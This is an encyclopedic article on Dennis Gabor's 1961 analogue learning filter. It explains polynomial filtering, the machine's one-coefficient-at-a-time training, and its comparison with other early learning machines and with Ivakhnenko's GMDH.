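# Dennis Gabor's Learning Filter: A Self-Adjusting Machine for Filtering, Prediction and Simulation (1961)

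## The problem: designing a filter too complicated to calculate

Dennis Gabor's learning filter was an analogue computer (a machine that represents numbers by continuous physical quantities such as voltages) that found its own settings by training on recorded signals. Trained on suitable recordings, it could remove noise from a signal, predict how the signal would continue, or imitate an unknown device. Gabor proposed the idea in 1954, and he, Wilby and Woodcock described the finished machine in *A universal non-linear filter, predictor and simulator which optimizes itself* (1961).

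Gabor (1900–1979) was a Hungarian-born electrical engineer who left Germany when Hitler came to power and settled in England. He joined Imperial College London in 1949 and won the 1971 Nobel Prize in Physics for holography. In the biographical note published with his Nobel lecture, *Holography, 1948-1971* (1971), he listed the "learning" machine among his projects at Imperial.

Around 1950, communications engineers wanted to recover messages from noisy signals, and designers of anti-aircraft guns wanted to predict where an aeroplane would be when the shell arrived. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had worked on gunnery during the Second World War, explained in *Cybernetics* (1948) why aiming these guns called for new mathematics. Aeroplanes had become so fast, compared with shells, that a gunner had to aim well ahead of the target. It was reasonable to assume the plane would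 fly straight until the first shell burst, after which the pilot would probably zigzag. But too sudden a turn would knock him unconscious or break up the plane, and the controls took time to act, so the plane's past path gave some information about its future path.

Both problems concern a *time series*, a sequence of measurements, or *samples*, of one quantity taken at successive moments. In this literature, a *filter* is a device or rule that turns present and past samples into an output, so a predictor is a filter too. A *linear filter* multiplies each sample by a fixed weight and adds the results. A *nonlinear filter* may also use products and powers of samples.

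To judge a filter, an engineer needs a record of the outputs it should produce, called the *target function*. For noise removal, the target is the signal without its noise; for prediction, it is the series itself some steps later. The usual measure of failure is the *mean-square error*, the squared difference between output and target, averaged over time. In the preface to the 1961 edition of his book, Wiener called this the simplest criterion, though by no means the only usable one. Much of its appeal is that minimizing it often leads to linear equations.

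### What Wiener and Kolmogorov had solved

By 1942 Wiener and the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had independently created the theory of the best linear filter. Kailath (1974) explains in *A View of Three Decades of Linear Filtering Theory* that their aims differed. Kolmogorov treated prediction comprehensively for series measured at separate moments, but paid no special attention to the explicit formulas that engineers need. Wiener worked with continuously varying signals, derived a formula for the best predictor, and also studied how to estimate a signal mixed with noise.

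According to *An Extension of Wiener's Theory of Prediction* (1950), the theory applies when the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical character does not change with time, and the designer knows the correlation functions of the signal and the noise. In practice, series are often not stationary. The *autocorrelation function* gives the average product of two samples of a series for each interval between them. The *cross-correlation function* does the same for samples from two different series, such as the input and the target.

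Getting from these averages to a filter was difficult. If a filter could use the whole record, future as well as past, a Fourier transform (which rewrites a signal as a mixture of frequencies) would solve the problem. A filter working in real time has only the past, and Kailath points out that the simple transform then fails. The designer must instead solve the Wiener–Hopf equation. This involves splitting the power spectrum of the received signal (the distribution of its power over frequencies) into two mirror-image factors, one of which determines the best filter that uses only the past. Engineers kept looking for easier methods. Bode and Shannon (1950), in *A Simplified Derivation of Linear Least Square Smoothing and Prediction Theory*, used electric circuit theory to derive the central results without integral equations. *Linear Least-Squares Smoothing and Prediction, with Applications*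 (1958) still presented techniques that avoid the harder mathematics.

### From calculus to simultaneous equations

In "Communication Theory and Cybernetics", Gabor (1954) worked with samples from the start. The sampling theorem justifies this by showing that 2*F* samples per second completely determine a signal with no frequencies above *F* cycles per second. For example, a telephone signal with nothing above 4,000 cycles per second is equivalent to 8,000 numbers a second. The designer can then replace a continuous function with a list of numbers, and most of the calculus with algebra.

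Take a filter that uses ten samples. Write f₀ for the present sample, f₁ for the one before it, and so on back to f₉. The output is

y = r₀f₀ + r₁f₁ + … + r₉f₉

where each r is a *coefficient*, an adjustable weight. Write g for the target. The mean-square error is the average of (g − y)², and at its minimum a very small change in any one coefficient makes no difference to it. That condition gives one equation per coefficient. The equation for r₀ is

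r₀·avg(f₀f₀) + r₁·avg(f₁f₀) + … + r₉·avg(f₉f₀) = avg(g f₀)

and the other nine have f₁, f₂ and so on in place of the final f₀ in each average. The averages on the left are values of the autocorrelation function, and those on the right are values of the cross-correlation between input and target. Once the designer has measured them, what remains is ten linear equations in ten unknowns.

A case with two samples shows the procedure. Suppose that a series has mean zero, that the average square of a sample is 1, that neighbouring samples have an average product of 0.8, and that samples two steps apart have an average product of 0.5. To predict the next sample from the last two, solve

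r₀ + 0.8r₁ = 0.8
0.8r₀ + r₁ = 0.5

The solution is r₀ ≈ 1.11 and r₁ ≈ −0.39, with a mean-square error of about 0.31. The error would be 0.36 for a predictor that used only the latest sample, and 1 for a predictor that always output zero.

The method is approximate because the exact value of a band-limited signal between sampling moments depends slightly on future samples, which a real-time filter has to ignore. This hardly matters in practice. Gabor noted that a designer who did not insist on the most economical circuit could skip solving the equations and construct the filter from simple functions of the correlation functions.

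Little of this algebra was new in 1954. Singleton (1950) had already derived such equations from correlations and extended them to polynomials in *Theory of Nonlinear Transducers*, a report from the Research Laboratory of Electronics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Gabor lectured at the same laboratory in autumn 1951, and it published the course as *Lectures on communication theory* (1952). He may well have known Singleton's report, but lecturing there does not prove that he did. The paper's proposal for cases with too many equations to solve is more distinctive.

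### Why products of samples matter

Singleton showed that if the signal and the noise both follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions, no nonlinear filter can achieve a smaller mean-square error than the best linear filter. But many signals are not Gaussian, and their correlation functions leave out useful information.

Suppose a signal consists of a tall peak followed by a short one, repeated at irregular times, while the noise consists of the same two peaks in the opposite order. Reversing a series in time does not change its autocorrelation function, so the signal and the noise have identical autocorrelations. If they occur equally often and independently, the best linear filter can only scale down the whole mixture. But the average products of three samples differ between the two orders, and a filter that multiplies samples together can use this difference.

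The natural extension of the linear filter is therefore a polynomial:

y = Σ rᵢ fᵢ + Σ rᵢⱼ fᵢfⱼ + Σ rᵢⱼₖ fᵢfⱼfₖ + …

The first sum is the linear filter again. The second contains every product of two samples, including squares, and the third contains every product of three, including cubes. Each sample or product is called a *term* and has its own coefficient.

A later example shows how much a single extra term can be worth. Lapedes and Farber (1987), in *Nonlinear Signal Processing Using Neural Networks*, tested prediction on the series

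x(n+1) = 4x(n)(1 − x(n))

where n counts forward in time. Starting from 0.2, the next values are 0.64, 0.92, 0.29 and 0.82 (rounded). For almost any starting value between 0 and 1 the series never settles down, and it passes virtually every test for randomness, although a one-line rule generates it.

Over a long stretch the mean is 1/2 and the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 1/8. The average product of successive values is 1/4, the square of the mean, so successive values are uncorrelated. This is because the rule is symmetrical about 1/2. Values equally far below and above 1/2, such as 0.2 and 0.8, lead to the same next value, in this case 0.64. A graph of the next value against the present one is therefore a symmetrical arch, and no sloping line fits it better than a flat one. Older samples do not help, since they are also uncorrelated with the next value. The best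 linear predictor, even with a constant added to its weighted sum, predicts 1/2 every time. Its mean-square error is 1/8, or a typical error of about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Now add the square of the present sample as a second term, with coefficients r for the sample and s for its square. Minimizing the mean-square error gives

(3/8)r + (5/16)s = 1/4
(5/16)r + (35/128)s = 5/32

and the only solution is r = 4, s = −4. Since 4x(n)(1 − x(n)) multiplies out to 4x(n) − 4x(n)², this predictor makes no error at all. Lapedes and Farber, who were advocating neural networks as an alternative, agreed that Gabor's polynomial method could recover this rule exactly. The example flatters the method, of course: the rule is itself a polynomial with two terms, and the series contains no noise. It does establish that a series can look like pure chance to every linear filter and still be perfectly predictable.

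### How fast the terms multiply

The drawback is that the number of terms grows quickly with their order. Ten samples give 10 first-order terms, 55 second-order terms (45 products of two different samples and 10 squares) and 220 third-order terms (120 products of three different samples, 90 products of one sample with the square of another, and 10 cubes).

| Order of term | 10 samples | 20 samples |
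|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 20 |
| Second | 55 | 210 |
| Third | 220 | 1,540 |
| Total | 285 | 1,770 |

For d samples and terms up to order m, Lapedes and Farber give the number of terms as (m + d)!/(m! d!), including one constant term. With ten samples, there are 286 terms up to third order, and fourth order adds another 715.

Each coefficient adds one equation. The equations remain linear because the polynomial multiplies samples together but never multiplies coefficients together. The nonlinear problem is therefore no harder in principle than the linear one, but it has 285 equations instead of ten. The work of solving simultaneous equations by ordinary elimination grows roughly as the cube of their number, so it increases by a factor of about 23,000. Designers could instead use relaxation, which starts from a guess and corrects it little by little, but with so many unknowns this also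 took a great deal of calculation.

The designer also has to measure the averages in the equations before solving them. The two equations for the series above contain averages of third and fourth powers. With third-order terms, the averages involve products of up to six samples. For a stationary series and ten samples, a linear filter needs 20 different averages, 10 from the input alone and 10 that involve the target, while the third-order polynomial needs 3,287. Rare large values dominate averages of high powers, so measuring them reliably takes a long record.

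Wiener had found a way to avoid the simultaneous equations in a related task, identifying an unknown device. As Singleton describes it, the experimenter feeds the device random noise of a known kind and replaces the plain products with special polynomials, chosen so that the average product of any two different ones is zero. Each coefficient can then be calculated separately from a single average. The method depends on choosing the input, which someone designing a filter for speech or aircraft tracks cannot do. Wiener remarked in 1961 that Gabor's use of the mean-square criterion was more general, since it applied to time series obtained by experience.

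In 1954 Gabor proposed avoiding this labour by building a "learning filter" that would, in effect, design itself. During a training period, the filter would automatically adjust its coefficients to their best values before going into use. The idea is sound because the error can be measured without knowing any of the 3,287 averages. The machine runs a record through the filter, compares the output with the target, and averages the squared differences. By keeping the coefficient changes that reduce this number, it moves toward the same minimum that the equations define. Gabor also thought that a different training program might teach the filter to recognize particular signals, perhaps including certain speech sounds.

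## How the 1961 machine computed, learned and was tested

Gabor and colleagues built the learning filter from an analogue computer, which calculated a polynomial, and a training device, which adjusted the polynomial's coefficients. The computer took 18 inputs and, in about two milliseconds, calculated 94 terms, each multiplied by its coefficient, and added them up. The inputs could be the last 18 samples of one signal or samples from several signals, such as nine from each of two.

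At two milliseconds per output, the machine could produce about 500 outputs a second, which by the sampling theorem is enough for a signal with no frequencies above 250 cycles per second. A telephone signal needs 8,000 samples a second, so the machine could have processed speech only from a recording slowed down at least sixteenfold. Training would still have been possible, because it uses recordings anyway, but the machine could not have been used live on a telephone line.

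### Eighty multipliers

Addition is easy in an analogue computer, because electric currents flowing into the same point add up. Multiplying by a coefficient is also easy, because a potentiometer (an adjustable resistor, like the volume control on a radio) passes on a chosen fraction of a voltage. Multiplying two varying voltages is much harder, and a nonlinear filter has to do it for every term above the first order.

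Several groups in London were working on this problem. Care (2008), in *From analogy-making to modelling*, a history of analogue computing, lists two Imperial College theses on it, one from 1957 on a low-frequency multiplier and one from 1959 on multiplication with transistor circuits. At King's College London, the physicists Deeley and MacKay developed a high-speed multiplier in the 1940s.

Gabor's machine contained 80 multipliers of a new type, called "piezomagnetic". Each could perform over 1,000 multiplications a second with an error of 0.5% or less. The figure must apply to each multiplier, since 1,000 a second for all 80 would allow only two multiplications per output. The name suggests a device that links magnetism with mechanical stress. Gabor and colleagues did not explain the mechanism in their abstract, and Wiener had questions about it.

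At this speed the machine had time for about two successive multiplications before each output. For example, one multiplier could form f₀f₁ and a second could multiply the result by f₂. The timing is consistent with a machine that used products of three samples as well as products of two, but this is an inference from the published speeds.

### What "universal" left out

A polynomial with enough terms can approximate any continuous function of a fixed number of inputs as closely as desired, provided the inputs stay within fixed limits. A polynomial filter is universal in this sense only if the number of terms is unlimited, so a machine with 94 terms is not universal.

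With 18 inputs, a full second-order polynomial has 190 terms: one constant, 18 first-order terms, 153 products of two different inputs and 18 squares. Third-order terms would add 1,140 more. Before training began, someone therefore had to choose which 94 terms to keep.

A designer who wanted a complete polynomial had to use fewer inputs. The table shows the largest number of inputs that would fit at each order.

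| Highest order | Inputs | Terms, including the constant | Products of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 19 | 0 |
| Second | 12 | 91 | 78 |
| Third | 6 | 84 | 77 |

Each product needs at least one multiplier, and a third-order product needs only one more if the machine has already multiplied two of its factors. Both nonlinear choices would therefore just fit within 80 multipliers. The designer could also keep all 18 inputs and select 76 of the many possible products. Gabor and colleagues did not state in the abstract which terms they kept or how they chose them.

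Training can reduce the coefficient of a useless term to zero, but it cannot add a missing one. For example, a machine with no squares or products could never learn the rule 4x − 4x² that Lapedes and Farber used.

### Training one coefficient at a time

The training procedure was simple:

1. The engineer chose a record of the input long enough to be representative, and a target function to go with it.
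2. The machine ran through the whole record, and the training device compared its output with the target by the mean-square error.
3. After the run, the training device adjusted one coefficient.
4. The same record ran through the machine again, and the device went on to further adjustments until the error was as small as the 94 terms allowed.

Gabor and colleagues wrote that their strategy made the error fall steadily from run to run, without describing the strategy itself in the abstract. The algebra shows how such a strategy can work. Write e for the present difference between target and output, and t for the value of one term. If the device increases that term's coefficient by δ, the new mean-square error is

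avg(e²) − 2δ·avg(et) + δ²·avg(t²)

As δ varies, this traces a parabola that opens upward. Its lowest point is at

δ = avg(et)/avg(t²)

A training device could find this value by measuring the two averages during a single run. It could also measure the error at three settings of the coefficient and calculate the lowest point of the parabola through the three resulting points. The second method requires measuring only the error, but it takes extra runs, and some trial settings may temporarily increase the error.

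Either way, training takes many runs. At two milliseconds per output, one run through a record of 5,000 samples would take ten seconds. Adjusting each of the 94 coefficients once, with one run per adjustment, would take about 16 minutes.

### Why the method reaches the best setting

The output is a weighted sum of the terms, so doubling a coefficient doubles that term's contribution, however complicated the term is. The mean-square error is therefore a quadratic function of the coefficients. With two coefficients, its graph is a bowl, and with 94 it has the same shape in more dimensions.

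A bowl-shaped error surface has no false minima, which are settings better than all those nearby but worse than one elsewhere. Adjusting one coefficient at a time also cannot get stuck partway down, because when changing any single coefficient no longer reduces the error, all the simultaneous equations for the best filter hold and the machine has reached the minimum. The starting values affect how long training takes but not the final error.

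Setting each coefficient in turn to its best value is a form of relaxation, done on the record instead of on paper.

How quickly it gets there depends on how much the terms overlap. Take two terms that each have an average square of 1 and an average product of 0.9, so that they mostly rise and fall together. Let u and v be the distances of their coefficients from the best values. The error in excess of the minimum is then

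E = u² + v² + 2(0.9)uv

The adjustment starts at u = v = −1 and alternates between the two coefficients, each time setting one to its best value given the current value of the other.

| Adjustment | u | v | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | −1 | 3.80 |
| First, to u | 0.9 | −1 | 0.19 |
| Second, to v | 0.9 | −0.81 | 0.154 |
| Third, to u | 0.729 | −0.81 | 0.125 |
| Fourth, to v | 0.729 | −0.656 | 0.101 |

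The first adjustment removes 95% of the excess error, but each later one multiplies what remains by 0.81, the square of 0.9, a reduction of only 19%. The bowl is a long, narrow valley that runs diagonally between the two axes. The first step reaches the valley floor, but the machine can move parallel to only one axis at a time, so it then descends in short zigzags. Reducing the remaining error by 99% takes 22 more adjustments. If the average product were 0.99 instead of 0.9, it would take about 230.

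If the terms did not overlap, E would be u² + v². The first adjustment would set u to zero, the second would set v to zero, and training would be finished.

Overlap is common in polynomials of this kind because neighbouring samples of a smooth signal are nearly equal, and a sample also overlaps with its own powers. In the series with the rule 4x − 4x², the sample and its square overlap so much that each adjustment after the first multiplies the error by 20/21. Halving the error takes about 14 adjustments, even though there are only two coefficients to find and no noise.

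Changing the form of the inputs can help. If the engineer subtracts 1/2 from each sample and calls the result z, the same rule becomes 1 − 4z². The machine now needs a constant and a square, which overlap less, and each adjustment after the first multiplies the error by 2/3. The best prediction stays the same, but training reaches it much sooner. Wiener's special polynomials remove the overlap altogether.

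### Three uses from three targets

The same machine could be a filter, a predictor or a simulator, depending on the records used to train it.

| Use | Input during training | Target function |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Signal with noise | The signal alone |
| Predictor | Past and present samples of a series | A later value of the same series |
| Simulator | The input to an unknown device | The device's output |

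To train a filter, the engineer needs a clean version of the signal, which is not available when the filter is in use. The engineer can instead record the signal beforehand in quiet conditions and add typical noise to it for training. The filter's performance is then limited by how closely the added noise matches the real noise.

Prediction is easier to arrange because any recording of the series already contains the values to be predicted, and no one needs to know why the series behaves as it does.

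To simulate a device, Gabor's machine needed only records of the device's inputs and outputs. After training, it behaved like the device as nearly as a 94-term polynomial could. In contrast, someone modelling a system with an analogue computer normally has to understand the system well enough to find an analogy for it. Care describes such computers as machines that represent one physical system by another that behaves analogously, such as a mass on a spring by a circuit of resistors and capacitors.

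Gabor and colleagues added that an engineer could read the device's nonlinear transfer function, the rule connecting its input to its output, from the final coefficients. This requires the coefficients themselves to be accurate, while imitation requires only accurate output. In the example with two overlapping terms, the first adjustment removes 95% of the excess error, yet the coefficients are still 0.9 and 1 away from their best values, almost as far as at the start. Their errors have opposite signs and largely cancel in the output. A machine that stopped there would imitate the device fairly well on similar inputs, but its coefficients would describe the device poorly. If two terms were always equal in the training record, further training could not show how to divide the weight between them.

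### What could go wrong

The guarantee that the error will fall applies only to the training record. If an aircraft in the record never turns left, the machine cannot learn about left turns from it. Polynomials are especially unreliable outside the range of their training data, because their higher-order terms grow fast. Doubling an input makes a third-order term up to eight times as large.

A record that is representative when the engineer makes it may also become out of date. The coefficients stay fixed after training, so if the noise changes character or the pilot adopts new tactics, the filter will still be the best one for the old conditions. To retrain it, the engineer needs a new record and a new target.

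If the training record is short, the machine can use some of its 94 adjustable coefficients to reproduce accidents of the noise. Suppose that part of the target is pure chance and that the record contains 940 independent samples. A fully trained machine's error would be about a tenth below the true noise level on this record and about a tenth above it on a new one. With only 94 independent samples, the machine could generally match the training record exactly, noise included, but would predict new data very badly. Neighbouring samples of a smooth signal are far from independent, so the record has to be longer than these numbers suggest. The safeguard is to measure the error on a second record not used in training.

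The multipliers were another source of error, though training could correct some of their faults. If one multiplier always gave a result 0.5% too large, the training device would settle on a coefficient about 0.5% smaller, and the output would be right. Nobody would need to notice the fault, because the device adjusted the coefficients according to the machine's actual output. But an engineer who worked out the transfer function from the coefficients would get a slightly wrong result, because the smaller coefficient compensates for the multiplier's fault.

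Training cannot compensate for errors that vary at random or drift after it ends. These errors matter most when large terms nearly cancel each other. For example, in the rule 4x − 4x², an x of 0.9 gives 3.6 − 3.24 = 0.36. An error of 0.005 in the square causes an error of 0.02 in the output, which is more than 5% of the correct value. Random errors also limit the training itself. Once an adjustment improves the result by less than the variation between two runs at the same setting, comparing runs no longer shows whether the adjustment helped. This happens sooner when terms overlap strongly, because each adjustment then brings so little improvement.

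### The first tests and the discussion

The Institution of Electrical Engineers' Measurement and Control Section discussed the paper on 6 December 1960, and a regional group discussed it in Manchester, before it appeared in the Institution's *Proceedings* in July 1961 (*Discussion on 'A universal non-linear filter, predictor and simulator which optimizes itself'*, 1961). The printed discussion occupies three pages directly after the paper. Its bibliographic record does not include the objections or the authors' replies.

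A two-page paper by Lubbock, *A self-optimizing non-linear filter* (1961), came next in the same issue. That month, the Institution's *Journal* also published a three-page article by Gabor, Wilby and Woodcock, *Non-linear filter, predictor and simulator* (1961), for readers who wanted less detail.

Gabor and colleagues tested the machine. In the abstract of the main paper, they mention a few examples of its first applications but do not identify the signals or give the errors. The numbers in the abstract are for the machine's size, speed and multiplier accuracy. They are good evidence that the group had built a working nonlinear computer of unusual size, but they do not show how much noise it removed, how far ahead it could predict, or whether its extra terms made it better than a linear filter on any real signal.

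## Its place among early learning machines, and what became of the method

Self-adjusting machines were no longer new when the Institution of Electrical Engineers discussed Gabor's in December 1960. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby had described his homeostat by 1952, and Albert Uttley his conditional probability machine by 1956. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM published his work on a checkers program that learned. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff reported on a small classifier called Adaline in June 1960. Gabor's 1954 proposal came before some of these but after Ashby's homeostat, so by these dates his was not the first learning machine.

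| Machine | What it adjusted | What guided the adjustment | What it could represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby's homeostat | Connections between four units | Whether a current had left its permitted range | A stable balance among the units |
| Uttley's machine | Stored frequencies of events | Which inputs occurred together | The probability of one event given others |
| Samuel's program | Weights for features of a position | Results of play | A weighted sum of the features |
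| Adaline | 17 weights | The error on each example | Classifications that a weighted sum can separate |
| Gabor's machine | 94 coefficients | The mean-square error over a whole run | Polynomials made of the chosen 94 terms |

### Learning without a target function

The homeostat had four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet. Every unit's output fed the other three, so a push on one magnet disturbed them all. If a current went outside its limits, a rotary switch moved to a new setting, and the machine tried again a few seconds later. Ashby had taken the settings from a table of random numbers. The four switches had 25 positions each, which gave 390,625 combinations.

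In the homeostat, a current outside its limits showed that the present setting was bad, but not which change would improve it. Trying every combination of settings at three seconds each would take about two weeks, so the homeostat could settle quickly only if many combinations were stable. Random search would have been hopeless for Gabor's machine, because even with just ten possible values for each of its 94 coefficients, there are 10⁹⁴ combinations.

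Uttley's machine counted how often its inputs occurred, alone and in every combination. If event B occurred in six of ten past observations, and A and B occurred together in three, the probability of A given B is 3/6, or 0.5. The machine stored probabilities as logarithms, so it could find this ratio by subtraction, which is much easier than division in an analogue machine. If B occurred and the probability of A was high enough, the machine could treat A as present even when it had not detected A. Its weakness was that the number of combinations grew rapidly with the number of inputs, from 31 for five inputs to 262,143 for 18.

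Alex Andrew, who worked on machine learning at the National Physical Laboratory, recalled two demonstrations in *1958 – Conditional Probability Computer / Trolley*, which includes his correspondence from 2009. In one, the five inputs stood for commands to sit and to beg, the two corresponding actions, and a bone as a reward. In the other, the computer steered a Meccano trolley along the edge between a black area and a white one. When the trolley lost the edge, it swung left or right, and the computer came to favour whichever swing had previously brought it back. The reward was another input whose occurrences the machine counted. The machine had no target function and did not measure an error.

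### Samuel's program and Adaline

Samuel's checkers program was closer to Gabor's filter, and Wiener himself drew the parallel. The program rated a position by features such as the number of pieces and their mobility, gave each feature a weight, and chose the move with the highest total. The features corresponded to the filter's terms and the weights to its coefficients. In Wiener's account, the program paused at times to find new weights, fitting the total to 1 for games it had won and 0 for games it had lost. After 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat Samuel. Wiener simplified the procedure. Samuel's program mainly corrected its weights by comparing its rating of a position with the rating it reached by looking several moves ahead.

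The result of a game is a much poorer guide than a target function, which gives the right output at every moment. *A Learning Machine in the Context of the General Control Problem* (Gaines and Andreae, 1966) describes an extreme case, in which a program had to steer a simulated car guided only by a signal that the car was near the middle of the road and pointing roughly straight. Starting with random steering, the program needed 40 actions on average to receive the signal once. In the discussion printed with the paper, W. K. Taylor argued that a critic, who only judges the results, is a teacher who supplies less information. Widrow replied that "learning with a critic" was still a useful name for learning without being given the desired response to each input. He said that learning with a teacher, who does supply that response, was always faster. In Widrow's terms, Gabor's machine and the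 original Adaline both learned with a teacher.

Adaline was about the size of a lunch pail. In *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, Widrow and Hoff (1960) described how an operator set up a simple pattern, such as a letter T, on a square of 16 switches. Each switch supplied +1 or −1. Adaline multiplied these inputs by 16 weights, added a seventeenth weight that acted as a threshold, and classified the pattern by the sum. The operator set the desired answer with another switch and read the error on a meter.

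The operator then changed each of the 17 weights by one seventeenth of the error, in the direction that reduced it. Because every input was +1 or −1, the 17 changes together removed the whole error for that pattern. Correcting the next pattern could bring back a little of the error on the previous one, but over many patterns the errors became small. Widrow and Hoff were still developing a way to automate the adjustments, while Gabor's machine had a training device to make them.

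With slightly smaller steps, Widrow and Hoff's rule would also work for a polynomial filter, because the output is still a weighted sum. It would change all 94 coefficients after every sample, or 5,000 times in a run of 5,000 samples, while Gabor's machine changed one coefficient at the end of each run. The disadvantage is that a single sample gives only a noisy estimate of the change needed. Widrow and Hoff found that faster adjustment left the weights less accurate, whereas the error of Gabor's machine fell steadily from run to run.

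Gabor's machine had a clear advantage in what it could represent. Suppose that a classifier has two inputs, each +1 or −1, and should answer +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Adaline's sum would be

a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂

The sums for the two cases in which the inputs differ add up to 2a₀, and so do the sums for the two cases in which they match. The first pair requires a₀ to be positive and the second requires it to be negative, so no setting of the weights works. A polynomial gives the right answer in all four cases with the single term −x₁x₂. Widrow and Hoff knew of this limit and pointed out that networks of Adalines could overcome it.

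Their report also covered an adjustable linear predictor much like the linear part of Gabor's filter. They showed that its mean-square error was a quadratic function of its weights and proposed an automatic "boss" that would improve the "worker" making the predictions. Both groups were building on Wiener's theory of prediction, and the close resemblance does not establish that either borrowed from the other.

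### Wiener's black and white boxes

Wiener's 1961 preface to *Cybernetics* is better evidence of how he saw Gabor's work. In it, he used *black box* for a device whose internal structure is unknown and *white box* for one built to a known plan. He wanted to make a white box turn itself into a working equivalent of a black box.

Wiener's own method sends the same random noise into both boxes and finds each coefficient from a single average. Feedback can set all the coefficients at once, so nobody has to read them from a dial. Wiener wrote that Gabor and the MIT engineer Amar Bose had described other methods of doing this, and that all of them involved some process of learning.

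### Bose's cells

Bose's method is the closest rival to Gabor's because it also finds a nonlinear filter from a recorded input and a desired output. Bose outlined it in 1955 in *Statistical Communication Theory*, a progress report by Lee, Jordan and colleagues, and developed it in his doctoral work, which MIT published in 1956 as *A Theory of Nonlinear Systems*. Bose's method came after Gabor's proposal but before Gabor's machine.

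Bose divided the range of each input into intervals. With two inputs, this divides a plane into rectangular cells, and with more inputs the cells have more dimensions. At any moment the inputs fall into exactly one cell. The filter gives a fixed output for each cell. The mean-square error is smallest when that output is the average of the target over all the moments when the inputs were in that cell.

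Since the cells do not overlap, changing the output for one has no effect on the others, so the filter can be adjusted without solving simultaneous equations or zigzagging slowly toward the minimum. To combine its inputs, the circuit needs only switches that detect which interval each input is in, rather than multipliers. Bose pointed out that his filter also avoids calculating a small output as the difference between large terms, which is where multiplier errors matter most in a polynomial.

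Bose's method predicts some series less accurately than a polynomial does. For the series with the rule 4x − 4x², the best filter of Bose's kind with ten equal cells between 0 and 1 has a mean-square error of about 0.007. The best linear predictor has an error of 0.125, but a polynomial with two terms has none. Cells work better for a target that jumps from 0 to 1 when x passes 1/2, because two cells reproduce the jump exactly and no finite polynomial can.

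The number of cells is a more serious problem. Three inputs with ten intervals each give 1,000 cells, and 18 inputs give 10¹⁸. Even with two intervals per input, 18 inputs give 262,144 cells, and the filter can learn nothing about a cell unless the training record includes inputs that fall in it. A polynomial can use many inputs with far fewer coefficients if someone chooses suitable terms.

### The multiplier and its missing amplitude range

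Wiener was especially interested in Gabor's multiplier because his own apparatus needed one too. A good multiplier, he explained, has to work over a large range of amplitudes and respond almost instantly. Gabor claimed a frequency range of up to about 1,000 cycles per second in his 1959 inaugural lecture at Imperial College, but gave neither the amplitude range nor the accuracy. Wiener wrote that he was "awaiting very eagerly" a statement of both.

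In the abstract of their 1961 paper, Gabor and colleagues gave the multiplication error as 0.5% or less, but the figure is hard to interpret because they did not give the amplitude range there. If the 0.5% is a proportion of the largest possible output, two inputs at a tenth of their maximum would have a product at only 1% of its maximum, and the error could be half as large as the product. Their speed of over 1,000 multiplications a second is also lower than it may seem when compared with the earlier claim, since a signal with frequencies up to 1,000 cycles per second needs 2,000 samples a second.

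Wiener also explained the principle of the device, which he credited to one of Gabor's students. Two magnetic coils attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their currents. The coils press on a piezoelectric crystal, which produces a voltage under pressure, so the voltage represents that product.

### Imitation as reproduction

In Chapter IX of *Cybernetics*, added in 1961, Wiener used this work to argue that machines can reproduce themselves. He said that he and Gabor had each developed part of the method for representing nonlinear devices.

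Wiener's argument depends on what counts as a copy. He saw a machine as a means of accomplishing certain purposes, so reproducing it meant making something that could perform the same functions, even with different parts. A white box that learns to behave like a black box meets this definition. Wiener asked whether this process was philosophically very different from a gene acting as a template for more copies of itself, or a virus turning its host's material into more viruses, though he did not claim that the details were the same.

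The analogy works best for how a pattern is passed on. Once the white box has learned, it can serve as the model for a second white box, and that one for a third, with small errors entering at each step. But this process copies only the machine's settings, and someone has to build each new box, with its multipliers and adjustable coefficients, before it can learn. Wiener treated construction as a separate question, and said that John von Neumann had already shown that a machine could be complicated enough to reproduce itself.

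### Why special hardware lost its appeal

By 1966, control engineers had doubts about learning filters in general. P. H. Hammond introduced the discussion of Gaines and Andreae's paper and six others. He thought pattern recognition was the most promising use of learning systems because it could tolerate long training, whereas training an automatic controller or an adaptive filter might mean running a factory or a communication link uneconomically for a long time. Gaines added that conventional analogue multipliers and integrators were neither stable nor cheap enough for learning machines that needed large numbers of them. Both objections apply to Gabor's machine, although neither man was speaking about it.

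The mathematics did not depend on that hardware. In the same discussion, Y. C. Ho described a method that fits a weighted sum by least squares, updating the coefficients with each new observation. In his experiments it approached the answer faster than a simpler correction rule. A digital computer can apply this method to a polynomial as easily as to any other weighted sum, without a separate multiplier for each product.

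### The Kolmogorov–Gabor polynomial

Gabor's polynomial became best known through the work of Alexey Ivakhnenko at the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv. In 1968 Ivakhnenko introduced the *group method of data handling* (GMDH), which builds a model from data and automatically sets the model's complexity. GMDH starts from a full polynomial that its users call the Kolmogorov–Gabor polynomial.

The name credits Gabor directly, but it matches the history only loosely. Kolmogorov's theory of prediction was linear, and Singleton had extended the equations to polynomials by 1950. The expression is also a version of a series that the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra had studied decades earlier, written for separate samples. Kolmogorov is probably included for the theory of prediction, and Gabor for proposing to learn the coefficients.

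### Building the polynomial in layers

Ivakhnenko's method never fits the full polynomial directly. In its best-known form, it works as follows:

1. Divide the data into two parts, A and B.
2. For every pair of inputs, u and v, use part A to find the best coefficients for the small polynomial a + bu + cv + duv + eu² + fv².
3. Measure the error of each small polynomial on part B, and keep only the best ones.
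4. Treat their outputs as new inputs, and repeat the second and third steps to make another layer.
5. Stop when a new layer no longer reduces the smallest error on part B.

Suppose the target is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and the inputs vary independently around zero. In the first layer, a polynomial in x₁ and x₂ can produce x₁x₂, and one in x₃ and x₄ can produce x₃x₄. Each product accounts for part of the target, so both polynomials do well on part B. A polynomial in the second layer completes the model by adding the two products.

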